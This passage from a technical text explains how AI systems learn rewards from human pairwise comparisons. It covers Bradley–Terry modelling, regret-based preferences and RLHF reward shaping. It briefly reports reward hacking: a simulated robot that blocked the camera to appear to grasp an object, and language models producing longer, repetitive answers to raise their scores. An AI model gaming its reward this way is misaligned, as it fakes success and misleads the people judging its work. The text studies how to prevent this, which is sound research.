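The order of outcomes doesn't show whether one large gain makes up for many small losses. Joppen and Fürnkranz give an example in which one move has led to results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and another to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first has the higher average (0.4 against 0.3), but the second wins two thirds of the pairwise comparisons. If the numbers are sums of money and the agent will make the choice many times, the first move is better, but an ordinal algorithm will prefer the second.

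Rare disasters cause the opposite problem. In a later version of *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) point out that their basic method would choose a treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills 49% over no treatment, because the treatment wins more than half the comparisons. The section on chemotherapy described the same fault in a method based on partial orders.

They therefore added a hierarchy of comparisons. The algorithm first looks only at whether patients die, and rules out treatments that do significantly worse in this respect. It then compares the remaining treatments on the full scale of well-being. In a simulation, each algorithm treated 500 patients, one after another, and could choose among four options:

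- a treatment that gives 80% of patients perfect health, scored 1, and kills 20%
- a treatment that gives 20% of patients perfect health and kills 80%
- a mild treatment that always leads to a well-being of 0.7
- no treatment, with a well-being of 0.6.

With the settings that led to the fewest deaths, an average of 2.4 patients died under the hierarchical method, compared with 40 under the basic ordinal method and 42 under a standard numerical one.

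The numerical method did badly because the experiment scored a death as 0, which gave the first treatment an average of 0.8, higher than the mild treatment's. Any score for death below −0.5 would have given the mild treatment the highest average, so changing that number would have fixed this case. With death scored at −1, however, the numerical method would still choose a treatment that cures 90% of patients and kills 10%, because its average would be 0.8.

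The hierarchical method would reject that treatment as soon as the difference in deaths became statistically significant. But someone has to choose the threshold for significance, and a small risk may not show up. If a treatment killed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of no deaths among 500 patients, in which case the first comparison would miss the risk.

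## A simulated backflip: learning from pairwise comparisons

Unlike ordinal methods, another approach uses many comparisons to estimate how far apart outcomes are, then trains the agent on the resulting numerical reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They showed a person pairs of short clips, asked which was better, and fitted a reward model to the answers. The robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time.

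A backflip is easy to recognize but hard to score. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a reward by hand, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives as a few lines of code:

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed).

The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, and they found the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons. The learned flip required about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

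### How the training worked

Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted in the simulation, and a standard algorithm trained it on the rewards that the reward model predicted.
2. A program picked pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell".
3. The reward model learned to predict all the answers given so far.

To pick useful pairs, the program kept several versions of the reward model and chose clips on which their predictions differed. The robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience during the backflip training. The person saw at most 45 minutes of it, at 1.5 seconds per clip.

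Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, this sometimes led the agent to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the same rally went on endlessly.

### Results against existing rewards

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had rewards. They hid these rewards from the agent and used them to measure its performance. In some runs a person compared the clips, and in others a program chose the clip with the higher hidden reward.

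On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the hidden reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the hidden reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success.

Human judges sometimes shaped the reward too. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom receives any reward. The judges favored any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons beat the one trained on the game's score with a similar algorithm.

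In Breakout and Space Invaders, however, agents trained on the program's comparisons improved a great deal but never matched those trained on the score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each result with human judges comes from a single training run.

The study also tried fitting the reward model to the clips' true total rewards instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so much in size. Neither method was consistently better on the games, where rewards were limited to a fixed range. Comparing single frames instead of clips would have required many more answers.

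Learning from comparisons does not prevent reward hacking. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

### From answers to numbers

The reward model turns comparisons into numbers through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the rating system used in chess. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over two clips. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

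P = exp(R₁)/[exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)] = 1/[1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)].

If the sums are equal, P is 50%. If the first is higher by 1, P is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, P is 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the answers people gave as probable as possible.

Suppose a reward model stores just three numbers, one for each kind of step: rotating backwards, standing and falling. All three start at 0. Clip A has two steps of rotating and one of standing, and clip B has three steps of standing. The model gives each clip a 50% chance, and the person prefers A. The rule for updating each number is

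new reward = old reward + α × (1 − P) × (steps of that kind in the preferred clip − steps of that kind in the other),

where α is the learning rate and P is the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. With α = 0.1, the reward for rotating rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1, and the reward for standing falls by the same amount. The model now gives A a 60% chance against B.

Next, the person prefers A to clip C, which has two steps of rotating and one of falling. The model had predicted this with a probability of only 47.5%. Both clips contain the same amount of rotation, so only the other two rewards change:

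| Kind of step | Start | After A beats B | After A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating backwards | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standing | 0 | −0.1 | −0.0475 |
| Falling | 0 | 0 | −0.0525 |

In practice the reward model is a neural network, so each update also affects similar steps that nobody has judged.

### The missing offset

The three rewards in the table add up to 0 in every column because the clips have equal length, so each update lowers some rewards by as much as it raises others. If the rewards had all started at 5, they would still average 5. Adding a constant c to every reward raises each three-step clip's sum by 3c, which leaves the difference between the sums and the predicted answers unchanged.

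The missing offset matters when the agent influences how long an episode lasts. In the maze, adding 2 to every reward made the longer corridor the better choice. Comparisons of equal-length clips can't rule out such a shift.

Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of 0 and removed variable endings from their tasks. When a simulated robot fell over, for example, the episode continued instead of restarting. They removed these endings because they would have given the agent information about the goal, but doing so also made the offset harmless.

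Comparing whole runs of different lengths can reveal the offset. In the maze, without discounting, the short corridor returns −2 and the long one −4. Adding 2 to every step changes these returns to 2 and 4, which reverses the predicted preference. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, comparisons of whole runs determine the optimal policy, because they leave unknown only a constant added to the entire return, which is the same for every policy.

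### How mistakes determine the distances

The scale of the learned rewards is also arbitrary. A more general version of the formula multiplies R₁ − R₂ by a number β, which describes how consistently people choose the better clip. If someone prefers one clip 73% of the time, the rewards could differ by 1 with β = 1, or by 0.1 with β = 10. Both fit the answers equally well, so designers usually set β to 1. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a fixed spread, 0.05 for the Atari games, so they could keep the algorithm's usual settings.

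The relative distances between outcomes matter, and they depend on how often people disagree with themselves or one another. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 94% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the distance from B to C is 2.8 times the distance from A to B.

Christiano and colleagues used a slightly different model. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The predicted probability becomes 0.9P + 0.05. With the same answers, the distance from B to C is now 4.0 times the distance from A to B.

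This can change the best policy. Suppose a robot can get B for certain or try a stunt that leads to A if it succeeds and C if it fails. Under the first model, the stunt is the better choice if its chance of success is above 73%. Under the second, the chance must be above 80%, so at 76% the best action depends on which model is used.

Asking people to compare A and C directly would help here, since the first model predicts they will prefer A 97.7% of the time and the second 94.7%. But *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that this doesn't always work. Even if only two noise models are possible, both can fit all the comparisons and still imply different optimal policies.

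People who never make mistakes would reveal even less. Their comparisons would give only a ranking, which isn't enough to determine whether a gamble is worth taking, as in the previous section's example.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't require a known noise model. It estimates only which of two policies is better, not by how much.

### Trade-offs in the instructions

The instructions to the judges also contained some of the designers' choices. For the hopping robot, the judges were to consider movement to the right first and use height only as a tiebreaker. This ranking of measurements is like HERON's, except that people apply it instead of a program.

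Another task was to move a robot arm towards a target. The judges were told to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at a medium distance to one in which it was close for part of the time and far away for the rest. If those two periods are equally long, this preference implies that the arm loses more reward by moving from a medium distance to a far one than it gains by moving to a close one. The designers thus restricted the rewards that the model could learn, even though they didn't write down any numbers.

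### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues question this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, although most people would prefer the first clip.

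They propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [rewards during the clip + V(end)],

where V is the return that the best policy would get from a state. If the agent starts 5 steps from the goal and moves 2 steps closer, the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it moves 2 steps away, the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting regrets in place of rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

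The negative of the regret equals the sum of the rewards plus V(end) − V(start). The added difference is potential-based shaping without discounting, and it uses the ideal potential, which designers normally can't compute. If people judge by regret, their answers already include this shaping.

To test this, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10×10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

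| Model | Average prediction error | Equivalent probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the error into a typical (geometric mean) probability. Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them well.

The advantage also depended on the amount of data. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from 18 to about 90 answers, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often, but with about 180 or more, both models always did. They had collected some of the comparisons to help the partial-return model, which had otherwise produced policies worse than acting at random.

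The regret model instead assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is hard in an unfamiliar task, and that they ignore luck. Someone who sees a clip of a winning lottery ticket would have to judge the decision to buy it rather than the prize.

### When the algorithm assumes the wrong model

Most systems assume that people judge by partial return, but people may judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the effects of this mismatch. The reward model learns the optimal advantage of each action, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. If it learns these values exactly, treating them as rewards does no harm, because shaping with the ideal potential would produce the same rewards.

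In practice the learned values contain errors, and the offset is again arbitrary. Suppose the best move from one square has a learned value of 0.05 instead of 0, and the move back has −0.02 instead of a larger penalty. The agent gains 0.03 on each round trip, so without discounting it will go back and forth forever, like the bicycle that rode in circles. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even in tasks where it should keep going.

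Knox and colleagues compared this use of the learned values with choosing the action with the highest learned value. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The sign of the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75.

Choosing the action with the highest value avoids the problem, because an offset doesn't change which action that is. Another remedy is to extend clips past the end of the episode with steps whose reward is fixed at 0, which gives the reward model a reference point. In the experiments, this brought the best value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

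Knox and colleagues think this explains why training language models on comparisons works so well. People usually compare single answers, and the algorithm treats each answer as a separate task, ignoring whatever follows it. Ignoring later turns in a long conversation is hard to justify if the learned numbers are rewards, but it is correct if they are advantages.

### Shaping a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training on such judgements. With language models, developers often fit a reward model to comparisons first and then train the language model to score highly on it. If training continues too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

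Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend changing the scores before the algorithm uses them. They argue that the reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares the score r of an answer with the score r_ref of a reference answer to the same question:

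reward = 1/[1 + exp(r_ref − r)].

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Raising the score from 0 to 1 point above the reference increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising it from 5 to 6 points above increases the reward by only 0.004, so training does little to push the model toward the very high scores that tend to be unreliable.

They trained a language model with 2 billion parameters using PPO. Another language model then judged how often its answers were better than those it gave before reinforcement learning. These are the results on one benchmark, adjusted for the length of the answers:

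| Reward used in training | Win rate after one pass through the data | Win rate at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Score rescaled using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint, a saved version of the model, using separate test questions, so PAR's figure in the last column can be lower. PAR kept a good model from getting worse, which makes it less critical when training stops, but it did not produce a better model than the original score could. The clipped reward probably failed because its limits rose with the average score. The paper reports that PAR led by at least 5 percentage points, but in this comparison it beat the rescaled score by only 3.8.

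PAR made little difference with GRPO, the algorithm that compares answers within a group. Fu and colleagues found no reward hacking in that experiment, even with the original scores.

Unlike potential-based shaping, PAR can change which policy is best. Suppose one way of answering always scores 1 point above the reference, while another scores 4 points above half the time and 1 point below the other half. The second averages 1.5 points above the reference, but under PAR it earns an average reward of 0.63, while the first earns 0.73. By using PAR, the designer has therefore made the model more cautious, even if nobody's comparisons favored caution.

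Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, go further and discard the distances that the reward model has learned. Their method scores each answer by the share of answers in its group that it equals or beats, then subtracts the group's average. Suppose the reward model gives four answers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0:

| Score from the reward model | GRPO advantage | Group preference advantage |
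|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.61 | −0.375 |
| 1.1 | −0.58 | −0.125 |
| 1.2 | −0.55 | 0.125 |
| 9.0 | 1.73 | 0.375 |

The new method gives a mistaken 9.0 much less influence, but if the score is correct, the method treats an outstanding answer as only slightly better than the next one.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on summaries and conversations with two language models. Answers from models trained with it beat those of the starting model 64% of the time on average, compared with 55% for GRPO. Its results also varied less across reward models of different sizes. With GRPO, answers grew longer and more repetitive as their scores rose, a form of reward hacking that Fu and colleagues did not see in their test.

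On mathematics problems, where a rule gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the two methods did almost equally well, with 47.4% and 47.0% correct. With only two possible rewards, there are no unreliable distances between rewards to discard.

### Is learning from comparisons harder?

In theory, learning from comparisons is only slightly harder than learning from rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that many algorithms designed for numerical rewards can learn from comparisons without any additional experience in the environment.

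Their method keeps a list of every reward function consistent with the answers so far. When the learning algorithm needs the reward for a trajectory and the functions on the list nearly agree on it, the method returns that value without asking anyone. Otherwise it asks people to compare the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory many times, calculates the reward from the share of votes, and removes the functions that don't fit. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function can be, not on how much experience the algorithm needs.

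The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards and that the noise model is known. It also assumes that a change in reward always affects people's answers, even when one trajectory is already much better.

The last condition can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. The bound on that number grows with 1/a², where a is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in reward into probabilities. For the Bradley–Terry curve, 1/a² is about 26 if differences go up to 1, but about 23,000 if they go up to 5 and 485 million if they go up to 10. When one answer is 10 points better, people choose the worse one only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so measuring the difference takes a very large number of comparisons. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses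 this problem by choosing more carefully which answers to compare.

Wang and colleagues also consider preferences that no reward function can represent because they form a cycle. For these, they look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy always exists if it may choose at random. In Weng's example, where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the solution is to use B about 92% of the time and A and C about 4% each.

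### How many comparisons are enough?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much a language model can gain from M comparisons. If the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average gain is at most

s × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)]).

K limits how far training may move the model from its starting point, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with n. With p = 1 and no limit from K, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow up to 5.4, which is only 38% more.

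The formula also indicates how to set K, which developers otherwise have to tune. K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one lets the model exploit errors in the reward model. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

The limit applies when developers choose the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about the rewards. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead chose pairs during training, favoring those the reward model could learn most from. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their language model did as well as one trained by the standard method on 200,000. They extrapolate that the advantage will reach a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons.

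Their algorithm also needed a new constant. The training signal for each answer is the predicted probability that it is the better of two, minus ½. If the probability is 70%, that answer gets 0.2 and the other gets −0.2. With this signal alone, performance eventually collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented this. If the constant were 0.05, the two signals would be 0.25 and −0.15.

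Both studies used a large reward model instead of human judges to choose the better answer, and Asghari and colleagues drew its choices from the Bradley–Terry formula that their algorithm assumes. In the 2017 experiments with Atari games, a set of human judgments was often only as useful as a 40% smaller set from a program, so real judges may require more comparisons than these results suggest.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also chooses which pairs to show people, and its guarantee on the number of answers depends on the problem. Designers can also save comparisons by supplying their own knowledge. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), they describe the structure of the task once, and this information corrects a reward model based on a vision-language model. A method that learned from comparisons alone needed about 670 to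 13,500 of them to do as well, depending on the task.
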